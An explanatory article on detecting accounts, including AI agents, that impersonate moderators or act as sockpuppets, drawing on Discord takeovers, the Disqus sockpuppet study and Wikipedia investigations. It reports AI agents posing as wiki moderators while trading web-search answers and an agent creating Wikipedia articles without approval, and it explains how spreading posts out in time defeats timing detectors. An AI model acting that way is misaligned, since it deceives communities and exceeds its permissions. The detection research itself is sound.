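# Detecting AI Agents That Impersonate Moderators and Established Forum Members

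## Who is being impersonated, and what a detector can look at

Online communities such as forums, chat servers and wikis depend on volunteers, especially moderators, who can delete posts and ban accounts. Most other members know a moderator only by a name, a picture and a record of past posts. Impersonation means presenting an account or message as coming from a particular trusted person or role that did not produce it. People did this long before AI could help, but an AI agent, a large language model (LLM) with tools that let it browse, post and reply by itself, can now do the writing and much of the work of running the account. Detection means trying to identify such accounts from what they write, how they behave and whom they interact with.

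In May 2025, a moderator's account on the server that Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, runs on the chat service Discord was used to announce a newly found vulnerability and send members to a website. The site asked for their seed phrase, the list of words that gives whoever holds it control of a wallet. According to ForkLog (2025), a cryptocurrency news site, one member reported being banned immediately after suggesting that hackers had got into the server.

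The account belonged to a real moderator, so a member who checked its name, role and history would have found nothing wrong. Only the request was odd. ForkLog attributes the incident to a hacker and does not mention AI, but members would have had the same reasons to trust the account if an AI agent had controlled it.

### Four situations

Ledger's case was an account takeover, in which someone else gains control of an existing account. This can happen through theft, sale or leaked credentials. According to the security company Bitdefender (2026), thieves want existing accounts because a new account that starts sending scam messages soon looks suspicious, while a stolen one comes with a friend list and memberships. Bitdefender cites reports that scam campaigns may have used tens of thousands of stolen Discord accounts so far in 2026.

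A moderator's account also gives an impersonator power over people who might object. Rocket Pool's *Incident Summary* (2023) records how an intruder took over a moderator's account on the cryptocurrency project's Discord server. The intruder got in at 0:19, although every moderator had two-factor login, and was banning people a minute later. Members detected the takeover and had alerted the community manager by 0:28, about nine minutes after it began. The manager removed a fake announcement of free tokens at 0:29, but the intruder still managed two more rounds of bans, and repairs lasted until 6:16. Krebs on Security (2023) describes a similar pattern on other cryptocurrency servers that spring, where intruders used hijacked administrator accounts to post late at night and delete the messages of anyone who objected.

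A lookalike account, unlike a stolen one, is a new account that copies a known member's picture, name or manner. The real member still holds the original account and can say so, which makes this the easiest kind of impersonation to settle once somebody asks. Some wiki software rejects a new name that differs from an existing one only by a similar-looking letter from another alphabet. A moderator badge also helps expose lookalikes, but not stolen accounts, because the thief gets the badge with the account. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents posed as moderators on a little-used German wiki while trading answers to a web-search task.

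Some accounts present an invented person who earns standing over months or years. Such an account impersonates no real individual, but it relies on the trust that communities give to long service or to a role such as journalist. Secondary Infektion, a Russian influence operation, ran one that investigators call the "Blue Man". *Early Experiments with Personas* reports that he wrote at least 226 posts on six platforms, beginning in January 2014, and that Facebook exposed him in May 2019. Other early personas in the operation fell silent, and the investigators found no repeat of the experiment outside the Russian-language space. One possible reason they give is that the audience gained did not justify the extra risk of discovery. An LLM reduces the labour of keeping a character going, but the risk remains because a long record gives investigators more to examine. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting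 AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that used its models to support invented journalists and a false think tank.

Last, a group of accounts may pose as independent voices. No single account needs much standing, because their apparent agreement persuades readers. A sockpuppet is an account whose operator runs at least one other in the same community, often to look like a different person. Whoever controls the group is the puppetmaster. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists*, traced nine accounts that targeted five swing districts during the US midterm elections. One of them, 4hgoat, deleted a passage that called an Arizona nominee a "moderate Democrat".

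Real operations mix these. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* describes a coordinated group that included copies of BBC News, Euronews and Meduza, so it was a set of sockpuppets and a set of lookalikes at once. (IFTAS is a trust-and-safety organisation for the Fediverse, the web of independently run social servers that includes Mastodon.)

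### Three questions a detector may answer

Detecting fake accounts can mean determining whether the person is the same as before, whether a machine is writing, or whether one operator runs several accounts together. For text, the first question is called authorship verification, which means deciding whether the writer of a set of known texts also wrote a questioned one. The table gives the true answer to each question in each situation.

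| Situation | Same person as before? | Machine writing? | Accounts run together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken-over account | No, from the takeover on | Possibly | Only if the thief holds several |
| Lookalike account | No, measured against the copied member | Possibly | Only if the impostor runs others |
| Invented person | Usually yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Group posing as independent voices | Usually yes, for each account | Possibly | Yes |

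The column on machine writing is the same in every row, so a moderator cannot use a detector of AI text, however good, to determine whether an account is stolen, copied, invented or part of a group. Detecting AI text doesn't establish deceit either, since an honest member may draft posts with an LLM. A detector could also miss a real impersonator, as the thief at Ledger may well have typed every word by hand.

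An account for an invented person poses a different problem. It can pass every test for a change of author, because its author has not changed. Consistency over time is good evidence that nobody has stolen an account, but it is no evidence that the owner exists.

Knowing that a machine is writing does not establish who is responsible for it. In March 2026, Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been creating articles without approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). The agent edited under its own name and impersonated nobody, and editors already knew that it was a machine. According to *The Interrogation* (2026), the agent's own blog post about the affair, one editor still asked for its operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, then emailed the account to ask whether the operator was answering. The agents on the German wiki identified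 themselves as OpenAI's, but the researchers had only the posts as evidence and had to infer who ran them. OpenAI later acknowledged the agents, which settled the question, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*.

Linking accounts does not establish who is using them either. Krebs on Security describes a volunteer who helps secure Discord servers and keeps his own database of users and messages. He looked up the "CEO" of a fake news server that thieves were using and found the same Discord ID under an older username. That username led to a young programmer whose GitHub page also listed the ID. But the programmer said he had lost the email account tied to his Discord login months earlier and had not used Discord since. The volunteer's records could not show whether the programmer was the scammer or someone else was using his account.

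### Writing style, behavioural metadata and network signals

Anyone who can read an account's posts can examine its writing style. Stylometry measures habits such as the use of function words ("of", "but", "which"), punctuation and recurring phrases to identify or compare authors. The content of posts is also evidence. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) showed that language models can use public posts to link pseudonymous accounts to each other or to real names, and that they do this better than older methods. Each small personal detail a user posts makes a match more likely. Such linking helps a moderator who suspects that two accounts have one owner, but it equally helps someone who wants to unmask a member with good reason to stay anonymous.

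Behavioural metadata is what an account leaves besides its words, such as posting times, session and IP records, reply habits and account age. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector for LLM-driven accounts, uses an account's sequence of actions. It compresses the record of those actions, much as one would compress a computer file, and measures how much shorter the record becomes. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a high compression ratio suggests automation. This method detects regularity, which is a trait of many bots but also of some people. It would not have caught the intruder at Rocket Pool, whose actions looked nothing like a bot's routine. The signs there were a mass ban and an announcement shortly after midnight.

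Network signals are patterns in who replies to, votes for or follows whom. They are most directly useful for judging whether accounts belong together. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram discussion for testing detectors, draws on several methods, including a framework by Pacheco and colleagues that connects accounts whose behaviour is unexpectedly similar, such as those that post the same content, use the same hashtags or are active at nearly the same moment. Giglietto and colleagues look for groups of pages that post the same links within short time windows. Both methods are weaker when accounts avoid repeating each other. Older spam campaigns had many accounts push one piece of content into a trending topic at once, and *TeleTwin* classes this as a surface signal that LLMs now make easy to avoid. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove that accounts are under common control, since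 fans of one football club post together without anyone directing them.

Access to this evidence depends on a person's role. Members can see posts, names, public replies and their timestamps. Moderators can typically also see deleted messages, reports from members and a log of bans, and those who work across several servers can compile their own records, as the volunteer in the Krebs story did. Normally only the platform has IP addresses and device records. Rocket Pool's team, for example, knew to the minute what the intruder had done but could only guess how the intruder got in. Its summary blamed a session hijacked over public wifi, which a reader promptly questioned. Discord holds the session records that might have settled the question.

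Some sites publish records that outsiders can study. The host of the German wiki publishes visitors' IP addresses, so Von Arx and colleagues could see that OpenAI-related addresses had visited the site the day before the agents abruptly stopped. Wikipedia's editing history is open to all, and Mantzarlis's *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (2026) points out that the site's anonymity invites sockpuppets, but its open records make them unusually easy to study. Wikipedia's data list almost 28,000 puppetmasters. Most forums have no comparable public list, partly because outsiders cannot see their records.

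### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each account a score. The usual summary of how well the scores work is the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random true case above a random innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To act on the scores, though, somebody has to choose a threshold and flag every account above it, and then other measures matter. Recall is the share of guilty accounts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are guilty, which is what a moderator about to press the ban button wants to know. Prevalence is the share of the examined accounts that really are impostors. The four are connected:

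precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, correct and wrong. As a share of all examined accounts, correct flags equal the share of accounts that are impostors times the fraction of impostors the detector catches. Wrong flags equal the share of accounts that are innocent times the fraction of innocent accounts the detector mistakes for impostors.

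When a platform screens a whole forum, almost every account it examines is innocent, so even a small false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. If a moderator runs the same detector on an account that members have reported for asking for seed phrases, a flag is much more likely to be correct, because impostors are common among accounts reported for that. The odds that a flagged account is an impostor equal the odds before the test, which depend on the circumstances, multiplied by the ratio of the detector's recall to its false-positive rate.

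The multiplier stays the same only if the detector's evidence is separate from whatever raised suspicion. If members report accounts because their prose has become strange, a style detector will tend to flag the innocent ones too, so its false-positive rate is higher among reported accounts than across the forum. Login records add more to these reports than a style test does, while a style test is more useful when the report is about an odd login.

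Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that checking every post with a large reasoning model is often too slow and expensive for big platforms, so these platforms tend to reserve such models for doubtful cases.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research from 2019 to 2024 and found some detectors with accuracy above 98%, while in other work up to 29.6% of LLM-enhanced bots escaped detection. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when impostors are rare. In a forum where one account in fifty is an impostor, a detector that clears every account is 98% accurate but has a recall of zero. The share of impostors is also usually unknown. BotPercent, described in *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided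 Feature Integration* (2026), estimates the share of bots in a community from the calibrated confidence of several detection models. This is better than a guess, but the estimate will miss any impostor that fools all the models.

IFTAS, which tracks suspected propaganda accounts and asks server operators to remove them, reported a "false positive rate" of 14 out of 2,140 identified accounts as of April 2026. Because all 2,140 accounts were flagged, this figure is one minus precision, not the false-positive rate, and it implies a precision of about 99.3%. The false-positive rate would require the number of innocent accounts that IFTAS examined and left alone. Recall would require the number of propaganda accounts it missed, which nobody knows. IFTAS invites people to report misidentified accounts, so the 14 may not include errors that nobody reported.

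The right detection threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Xiong and colleagues describe an asymmetry in which a missed account lets harm spread and a false accusation erodes users' trust. If a moderator's account has just asked members for their seed phrases, locking it wrongly for an hour does little harm, while failing to catch an impersonator may let a thief empty someone's wallet. Wrongly banning a ten-year member whose prose has lately become smoother may drive that member away for good.

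## Sockpuppets in nine comment communities

Measuring a detector's precision or recall requires knowing which accounts are actually deceptive, and forums rarely know. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known attempt to get around this problem for sockpuppets. Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites, gave the researchers a complete record of activity in nine communities: CNN, Fox News, Breitbart, NPR, The Hill, the baseball site MLB, the games site IGN, the entertainment site A.V. Club and the music site allkpop. The record covered 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts, with an anonymised IP address for every post.

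In these records, the researchers identified 1,623 groups of sockpuppets containing 3,656 accounts, or about one account in 800. The accounts date from before language models could write convincing comments, so the findings describe sockpuppets run by people.

### The labelling rule

Disqus had no list of known sockpuppets, so the researchers had to infer common control from behaviour. They borrowed the idea from Wikipedia's administrators, who look for accounts that make similar edits to one article at about the same time from the same IP address. The procedure had four steps:

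1. In each community, drop the 5% of IP addresses with the heaviest use. A whole company or country may reach the internet through one address, so sharing it means little.
2. Drop the 5% of accounts that posted from the most addresses, since such accounts are likely to share one with a stranger by chance.
3. Link two accounts if they posted from the same address, in the same discussion (all the comments under one news article), within 15 minutes of each other, and did so in at least three discussions.
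4. Collect linked accounts into groups, so that every account has a link to at least one other in its group.

The fourth step can put two accounts in the same group without a direct link between them, if both are linked to a third. This mattered little here because most groups contained only two accounts.

Windows longer than 15 minutes gave similar results. Earlier research had associated common ownership with posts that are close together in time and similar in length. The researchers tried different minimum numbers of discussions and chose three because linked accounts were most alike on both measures at that number. They wanted few false positives and accepted that a strict rule would miss many sockpuppets.

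Sockpuppets wrote 699 posts on average and ordinary users 19, partly because an account with one or two posts cannot meet the rule for labelling sockpuppets. Comparing the two groups directly would mostly have shown how heavy users differ from light ones, so Kumar and colleagues compared each sockpuppet with an ordinary user who had written a similar number of posts in the same discussions.

### What set the sockpuppets apart

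| Measure | Sockpuppets | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that are replies | 65% | 51% |
| Downvotes as a share of votes received | 51% | 43% |
| Posts that members reported | 5% | 2.6% |
| Posts that moderators deleted | 11% | 8% |
| Accounts that moderators blocked | 9% | 7% |
| Words such as "I" | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Words per sentence | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Threads in which both accounts of a pair posted | 6.57 | 0.33 |
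| Votes between the two accounts of a pair | 9.35 | 0.40 |

The differences in language are tiny. A statistical test on millions of posts will detect two extra uses of "I" or a similar word per thousand words, but no moderator would notice them. Sockpuppets also swore slightly more, and their posts were about as readable as anyone else's. The community treated them more harshly, which suggests that members and moderators were reacting to something in the posts. Still, moderators did not delete 89% of sockpuppets' posts, so a deleted comment is weak evidence that its writer has a second account.

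The large differences are in the last two rows, which describe pairs of accounts. Two accounts with one owner met in the same threads about twenty times as often as two ordinary users, and voted on each other's posts more than twenty times as often. The less active account in a pair gave the main account 14.2 votes and received 4.5 in return. Almost all of these votes were positive, but so were 95% of the votes between ordinary users, so the useful sign is how often two accounts vote for each other.

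Reply networks differed less. Sockpuppets had about as many accounts around them as their ordinary matches (roughly 291), but those accounts were slightly more likely to have replied to one another. The clustering coefficient, which measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.52 for sockpuppets and 0.49 for ordinary users.

The researchers also found that, on average, puppetmasters do not lead double lives, with one respectable account and one nasty one. A puppetmaster's two accounts were more similar to each other in features such as word length, function words and readability than either was to a matched ordinary user's account. This is what one would expect if people keep their writing habits when they switch accounts.

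### Pretenders and supporters

Some people with two accounts don't hide that they own both. To separate them from those who do, Kumar and colleagues counted how many single-character changes would turn one display name into the other. The distribution of these counts had one peak for random pairs of users and two for sockpuppet pairs. The researchers called pairs that differed by five or more changes pretenders, and pairs with nearly identical names non-pretenders, since readers could easily guess that one person owned both. They found 947 groups of pretenders and 403 of non-pretenders.

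Pretenders tended to post from their accounts in the same discussions, and members reported 6% of their posts, against 3% for non-pretenders. Non-pretenders mostly used their accounts in separate discussions and wrote longer posts. Some may have wanted one account for politics and another for baseball, and a community that banned every sockpuppet would ban them too. The measure is crude, however, because it would count someone who picked an unrelated second name for privacy as a pretender.

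Email addresses and display names fit the idea that some owners were hiding. The part of the email address before the @ sign, which other members never saw, was 50% more similar within sockpuppet pairs than within random pairs, while display names were only 25% more similar. The researchers suggest that people took more trouble to disguise what was public.

Sockpuppets also differed in whether they supported their partner accounts. The researchers examined replies to a partner, or to somebody who had replied to the partner, and compared the share of agreeing words with the share of negating or dissenting ones. By this measure, 30% of sockpuppets were supporters, 60% were neutral and 10% were dissenters, who argued with their partner, perhaps to draw attention or to make the opposing view look foolish. Of the supporters, 74% were pretenders, compared with 70% of the neutral accounts and 58%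 of the dissenters. The researchers conclude that pretending matters most to somebody who wants to fake a consensus. The gap between 74% and 70% is weak evidence for that, and a word count will classify a sarcastic "yeah, right" as agreement.

Readers can sometimes spot sockpuppets without statistics. In one exchange from the data, an account praised a blog post as possibly the best it had ever read, its partner account thanked it, and an ordinary user told them to stop talking to themselves.

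### Judging one account and judging two

Kumar and colleagues then trained a classifier on three sets of features. Activity features included posting frequency, the share of replies and the shape of the reply network. Community features covered votes, reports, deletions and blocks, and post features covered the writing.

In the first task, the classifier had to tell individual sockpuppets from matched ordinary users. It reached an AUC of 0.68 with all the features and 0.59 with activity features alone, the best single set.

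In the second task, the researchers gave the classifier an account they had already labelled a sockpuppet and two others, its partner and a matched ordinary user. The AUC rose to 0.91 (0.90 in the paper's introduction). Activity features alone reached 0.86, and community features only 0.56.

Pairs of sockpuppets are easier to detect than single ones because being a sockpuppet is a relation between accounts. Somebody who replies a lot and collects downvotes may just be argumentative, as thousands of honest members are. With two accounts to compare, a habit that means nothing in one account becomes evidence if both share it, and the classifier can also count the threads where they appear together. Pair detection also starts after the hardest part, since somebody must already have found the first sockpuppet. That suits a moderator who has caught one account through a report or a slip and wants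 to know which other accounts the same person runs.

Suppose that 200 ordinary members regularly post in the same discussions as the known sockpuppet. At 0.91, about 18 of them (9%) would on average still score above the sockpuppet's partner. The ranking shortens the search considerably, but a moderator who banned the top name on the list would often ban the wrong person.

Sockpuppets are much harder to find without a known account to start from. The NPR community had 65,662 users, or about 2.2 billion possible pairs, and the researchers found 28 sockpuppet groups among its users. A detector searching all of those pairs would need a false-positive rate close to zero.

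### What the labels build in

The 0.91 depends on labels that nobody could check against confirmed cases, and the labels favour the features that did best. An account counted as a sockpuppet only if it had posted within minutes of another account in the same discussion at least three times. The activity features measured the time between posts and the threads two accounts shared, so the classifier partly learned the researchers' own labelling rule.

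Matching reduces this problem because the ordinary user in each comparison had posted in the same discussions as the known sockpuppet, but that user did not have to post within 15 minutes of the sockpuppet. The choice of three discussions is also slightly circular, because the researchers picked the value at which linked accounts were most alike in timing and post length, and then used timing and post length as features.

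The rule for linking accounts ignores votes, names, email addresses and wording, so the mutual voting and similar email addresses are separate evidence that many of the linked accounts did have one owner. However, a married couple could produce much of the same evidence. Two people who commented on the same game on a sports site from their home connection would meet the rule, and they might also vote for each other and have a shared surname in their email addresses. The filter removes only the most heavily shared IP addresses, so a home connection would normally pass it.

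The rule also misses throwaway accounts used once and abandoned, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. It will miss any owner who, deliberately or not, keeps two accounts apart in time, place or topic. The figure of one in 800 is therefore better read as the rate of easily detected sockpuppets, and the AUC of 0.91 as performance on those.

### Accounts that never overlap

Ban evasion offers a partial test, because the second account appears only after moderators have banned the first. The two can never share a discussion at the same time, which removes the signal that Kumar's labels depend on. Some researchers treat ban evasion as a separate problem. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025), for example, counts accounts as sockpuppets only if someone ran them concurrently at some point.

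Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, built 8,551 such pairs from accounts that Wikipedia's moderators had identified as having one owner. The new account typically appeared about five days after the ban. Using a new account's first three edits, a simple classifier distinguished returning users from harmless newcomers with an AUC of 0.85. A second classifier, applied to accounts that moderators had already caught misbehaving, distinguished ban evaders from other offenders with an AUC of 0.90. Dates and durations alone were close to useless for separating returning users from newcomers (AUC 0.50). The useful features were which pages the accounts edited and what they wrote.

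In a third task, the classifier ranked about 50 recently banned accounts as possible predecessors of a known evader. It put the right one in the top five 99% of the time.

So a method can link two accounts without shared sessions, at least when the owner returns to the same obsession. The scores also overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the non-matching accounts for each test by ban date, without regard to topic, and two unrelated accounts on Wikipedia almost never edit the same pages. Kumar's classifier had the harder task of picking between users from the same discussions. The labels may also be circular in a new way, since moderators are more likely to notice an evader who goes back to the old pages. According to Reddit figures cited by Niverthi and colleagues, moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders, and the other 90% may behave quite differently.

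Language models have since reduced the need for even a shared topic. In one experiment in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, the researchers split people's Reddit histories into earlier and later halves a year apart, then used an LLM-based system to find the matching half among 10,000 candidates. It linked about a third of users at 99% precision. These users weren't trying to look like two people, and each had a match to find. When only one user in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system still found about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

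### One operator with many agents

The advice to compare accounts rather than judge them one at a time should also apply to AI agents, because accounts that fake a consensus have to appear in the same places and support each other, whether a person or an AI writes the posts. It is less clear whether the particular signs carry over.

Timing exposed one group on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Kumar's 15-minute window would have been wide enough to catch them, given access to their IP addresses.

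The accounts' writing did not expose them. Comments by different accounts in the group had a similarity score of 0.160, about the same as comments by a single account in the group (0.157), while a typical account's own comments scored 0.258. Li takes this to mean that the group had either several operators or one who deliberately varied the text. A common source would also produce equal scores. The conclusion that one person ran all four accounts rests mainly on the timing, so it has the same weakness as the Disqus labels.

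Detectors that rely on timing can fail when accounts spread out their posts. *TeleTwin* inserted LLM-written campaigns into real Telegram data, so the campaign channels were known, and tested a detector that looks for accounts posting at the same moments. Its AUC was 0.95 to 0.97 when the campaign's channels posted within five minutes of each other, but 0.42 to 0.54, about chance, when they posted hours apart. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better, and found every campaign that pushed its message four times a day. When a campaign pushed one vaguer message a day, at most one of the ten channels this detector ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

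The same detector almost stopped working when LLMs also wrote the ordinary channels' posts, because those channels already resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones. The detector also wrongly flagged some channels that had merely picked up the campaign's story. In a forum, that would mean flagging members whom the sockpuppets had persuaded.

Writing style is probably the sign of sockpuppetry that carries over worst to AI agents. The puppetmasters in Kumar's study wrote alike across accounts because one person was typing. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran simulated networks of agents on five models. From the wording alone, they could identify the model behind an agent 92% of the time, but its assigned character only 33% of the time. Two agents that write alike may therefore share only a popular model,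 and one operator who uses several models may look like several people.

Without trustworthy labels, it is hard even to say how common multi-agent operators are, as the counts from platforms for AI agents show:

- On Moltbook, *Form Without Function* (2026) matched agents to the X accounts listed as their owners. Of 106,916 owners, 99.99% had exactly one agent.
- According to Li, the security company Wiz found an exposed Moltbook database that showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or 88 each.
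- *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked on Moltbook for signs such as identical posts, shared activity windows and numbered names, and found at least one in 13.7% of 27,270 agents.
- *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) labelled 66.1% of 174,458 agents as "puppets".

These studies cover different periods and sets of agents, but much of their disagreement comes from what they counted. The X accounts are weak evidence of separate owners, since one person can open many and the median account had no followers. The 66.1% is weak evidence of shared owners, since nearly all of it comes from agents that posted in very rapid bursts or repeated content, while the test for synchronised posting flagged only 27. Rapid posting shows that software is running an account, as expected for an AI agent, but not that its operator has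 another account. A manual check of 200 flagged accounts confirmed 94% of them, but that result depends on how the check defined a puppet.

Wiz's figure seems the most independent, because it came from the platform's ownership records rather than the agents' behavior. A forum that hosts AI agents could keep such records by making every operator register. It could not rely on IP addresses as Kumar did, because unrelated agents may run from the same cloud provider's addresses. A shared address would therefore be much weaker evidence of a common operator than it was for people commenting from home. Dropping the busiest addresses, as Kumar's filter did, could remove the agents along with the false matches.

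Larger groups of sockpuppets may be easier to investigate. Kumar's groups were mostly pairs, and the researchers left larger groups to future work. Twenty agents that back each other up form 190 pairs, and a slip in any pair gives a moderator somewhere to start. But because the grouping step needs only one link per account, a single false match could also pull an innocent member into the group.

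## Sockpuppet investigations on Wikipedia

The Disqus researchers had to infer which accounts shared an owner. On Wikipedia, volunteers decide that question case by case and publish their verdicts, giving researchers thousands of decided cases for training and testing detectors. Because the verdicts are human judgements, a detector trained on them can only learn to find the kinds of sockpuppets that investigators already catch.

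### How a case proceeds

Wikipedia's policy allows alternative accounts but prohibits using several accounts to manipulate discussions or evade a block. An editor who keeps an alternative account unlinked should stay away from any article or topic that the other account edits, because even harmless copy-editing may look like sockpuppetry.

Anyone can open a sockpuppet investigation. According to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, the accuser must immediately provide evidence as diffs, which are links that show exactly what an edit changed. Administrators ignore vague accusations. According to *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013), the usual evidence is that the accounts edit the same articles, vandalise them in the same way, appeared at about the same time or vote alike in disagreements. The accuser does not have to notify the accused editor, and in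 most cases should not.

An administrator, or a clerk who helps run the process, then compares the accounts' behaviour and decides whether one person probably runs them. If the evidence justifies suspicion but not a block, they can ask for a technical check. The tool for this is called CheckUser, as are the trusted editors who may use it. The tool shows which IP addresses an account has used, who else has edited from them and what browsers they used. CheckUsers look at these records only when somebody has submitted clear behavioural evidence, and they almost never publicly connect a named account to an address.

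This order protects privacy, since an accusation alone is not enough to have someone's logs checked. It probably also makes the logs more reliable as evidence, since strangers who happen to share an IP address are unlikely to have made the same odd edits. Wikipedia's page on dealing with sockpuppets calls behavioural analysis the most important tool and CheckUser only one of several.

CheckUser is also useful for finding accounts that nobody has reported. In 2015, an investigation uncovered 381 sockpuppets that had been extorting money from businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected. The editors named the operation Orangemoody, after the first account they found. In 2025, developers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, added a feature that uses software signals to alert CheckUsers to suspicious accounts without waiting for an editor to become suspicious,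 according to *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* on Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker.

When investigators confirm a case, administrators block the sockpuppets indefinitely and decide separately whether to block the main account. In *How to file a good SPI* (sockpuppet investigation), an editor called Blablubbs warns that a case may go untouched for days or weeks. On 11 December 2025, the public list had about 80 open cases, the oldest from 13 August. In 35 of them, a CheckUser had already finished the technical check. Those cases still needed somebody to weigh the results and act on them, so faster access to logs would not have cleared the backlog.

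### What a wrongly accused editor can do

A blocked editor can appeal, and administrators who were not involved in the block will review it. Wikipedia's page on appealing a block distinguishes editors blocked because their account seemed connected to a serious breach of the rules from editors accidentally affected by a block on someone else. Accidental blocks are usually easier to fix because they were meant for someone else.

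Somebody whom investigators mistake for a sockpuppet has to prove that they aren't one, and may not be able to see all the evidence. CheckUsers can examine the logs, but they turn down requests to "prove your innocence", according to Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases*. Finding no link between the accounts would prove little anyway, since one person can use two internet connections. The best defence is usually an innocent explanation for the similarities, such as an online discussion that sent several people to the same article.

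CheckUsers can make mistakes or abuse their position, so the software logs every check and an ombuds commission audits their conduct. In 2015, a CheckUser in Britain lost his access after publicly connecting an account to a senior Conservative politician on weak evidence. On the Croatian Wikipedia, a clique of administrators got an ally appointed as CheckUser, who later fabricated data to try to clear one of the administrators. Outsiders could not easily discover this because the evidence was confidential under the privacy rules that protect editors.

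Investigators' error rate is hard to estimate, partly because Wikipedia does not archive the cases of falsely accused editors together. A mistaken block can last a long time. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now a critic of it, sampled 10,000 blocks of all kinds in June 2025 and found that 47% were indefinite.

### Temporary accounts for logged-out editors

People can edit Wikipedia without logging in, and until recently the site showed their IP address in place of a name. In 2021, Stanford's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* listed these addresses among the public records that made the site easy to investigate.

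English Wikipedia replaced the public IP addresses of logged-out editors with temporary accounts on 4 November 2025, after more than a thousand other wikis had done so, as Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) reported in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*. These editors now appear under names such as ~2025-12345-67. Each name depends on a cookie in the editor's browser and expires after 90 days. According to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, administrators, CheckUsers and editors with a special permission can still see the IP address behind each edit for 90 days.

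Little changed for registered accounts, because only CheckUsers could ever see their IP addresses. The change mostly affects ordinary editors building a case against people who edit without logging in. Ordinary editors could previously see whether two such people shared a network. Now they must argue from behaviour or ask someone with access to the addresses, although anyone can still look up roughly how many temporary accounts are active in the same IP range.

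Temporary names also make it easier to mistake an innocent person for a sockpuppeteer. Someone who switches from a phone to a laptop, or whose name expires during a discussion, will seem to be two people. Agreement between two temporary names is therefore weaker evidence of deceit than agreement between two registered accounts.

Editors with access to temporary accounts' IP addresses may publicly link two of these accounts if they reasonably believe it is necessary, but they generally may not publish the addresses. They may do so in particularly complex sockpuppet cases, but must remove an address once nobody needs it. On 11 December 2025, Wikipedia explicitly banned naming an IP address alongside its temporary account in the public reason for a block, as Sifaoui (2025) describes in *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*. It also stopped treating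 a single mistaken disclosure as grounds for removing an editor's access.

The foundation compared the 30 days before the change with 30 days after it on English and Spanish Wikipedia and two other large projects. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* records no significant change in edits, new registrations or total blocks, though a smaller share of the blocks were on IP addresses. This is reassuring about vandalism, which administrators can see and block without knowing who did it. It is weaker evidence about sockpuppets, because unnoticed sockpuppets are not blocked.

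### Training on one accused account

In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Luc Raszewski and Christine De Kock used the archive to build a dataset of 23,610 investigations for training a detector. For each investigation, they collected the confirmed sockpuppets' edits and, for comparison, other people's edits to the same articles in the same period. They aimed for two comparison edits per sockpuppet edit. The detector's input was only the article's title and the edit summary, a short note in which an editor explains a change. These summaries averaged 45 characters.

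Earlier researchers had trained their detectors on edits from several accounts in a sockpuppet group, so if the owner wrote differently on a second account, the training data already included examples of that style. Raszewski and De Kock trained only on the group's most active account, then tested whether the detector could identify edits by the owner's other accounts. This is closer to a real case, where investigators suspect one account and want to know which others have the same owner.

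One account provides little text, so the researchers wanted the detector to start with experience from other cases. The obvious way is to pool all the old cases and train one model on them. But a pooled model learns what sockpuppets have in common, when the question is what distinguishes this owner from everybody else. The researchers used a procedure called Reptile, which instead looks for a good starting point from which a model can learn any new owner's habits quickly:

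1. Start with one shared model, which is just a large set of adjustable numbers.
2. Take one old investigation, copy the shared model and train the copy briefly on that case, in five small steps.
3. Move each number in the shared model a fifth of the way towards its value in the trained copy, then discard the copy.
4. Repeat this with the next investigation, going through all 12,194 training cases five times.
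5. For a new case, copy the shared model again and train the copy on the accused account's edits. Use it to score edits by other accounts.

If θ is the shared model's numbers and θ′ is the copy's after training, the third step is θ ← θ + 0.2(θ′ − θ). No single case moves the shared model far. Over thousands of cases, changes that help with only one owner tend to cancel out, while changes that help with most owners add up.

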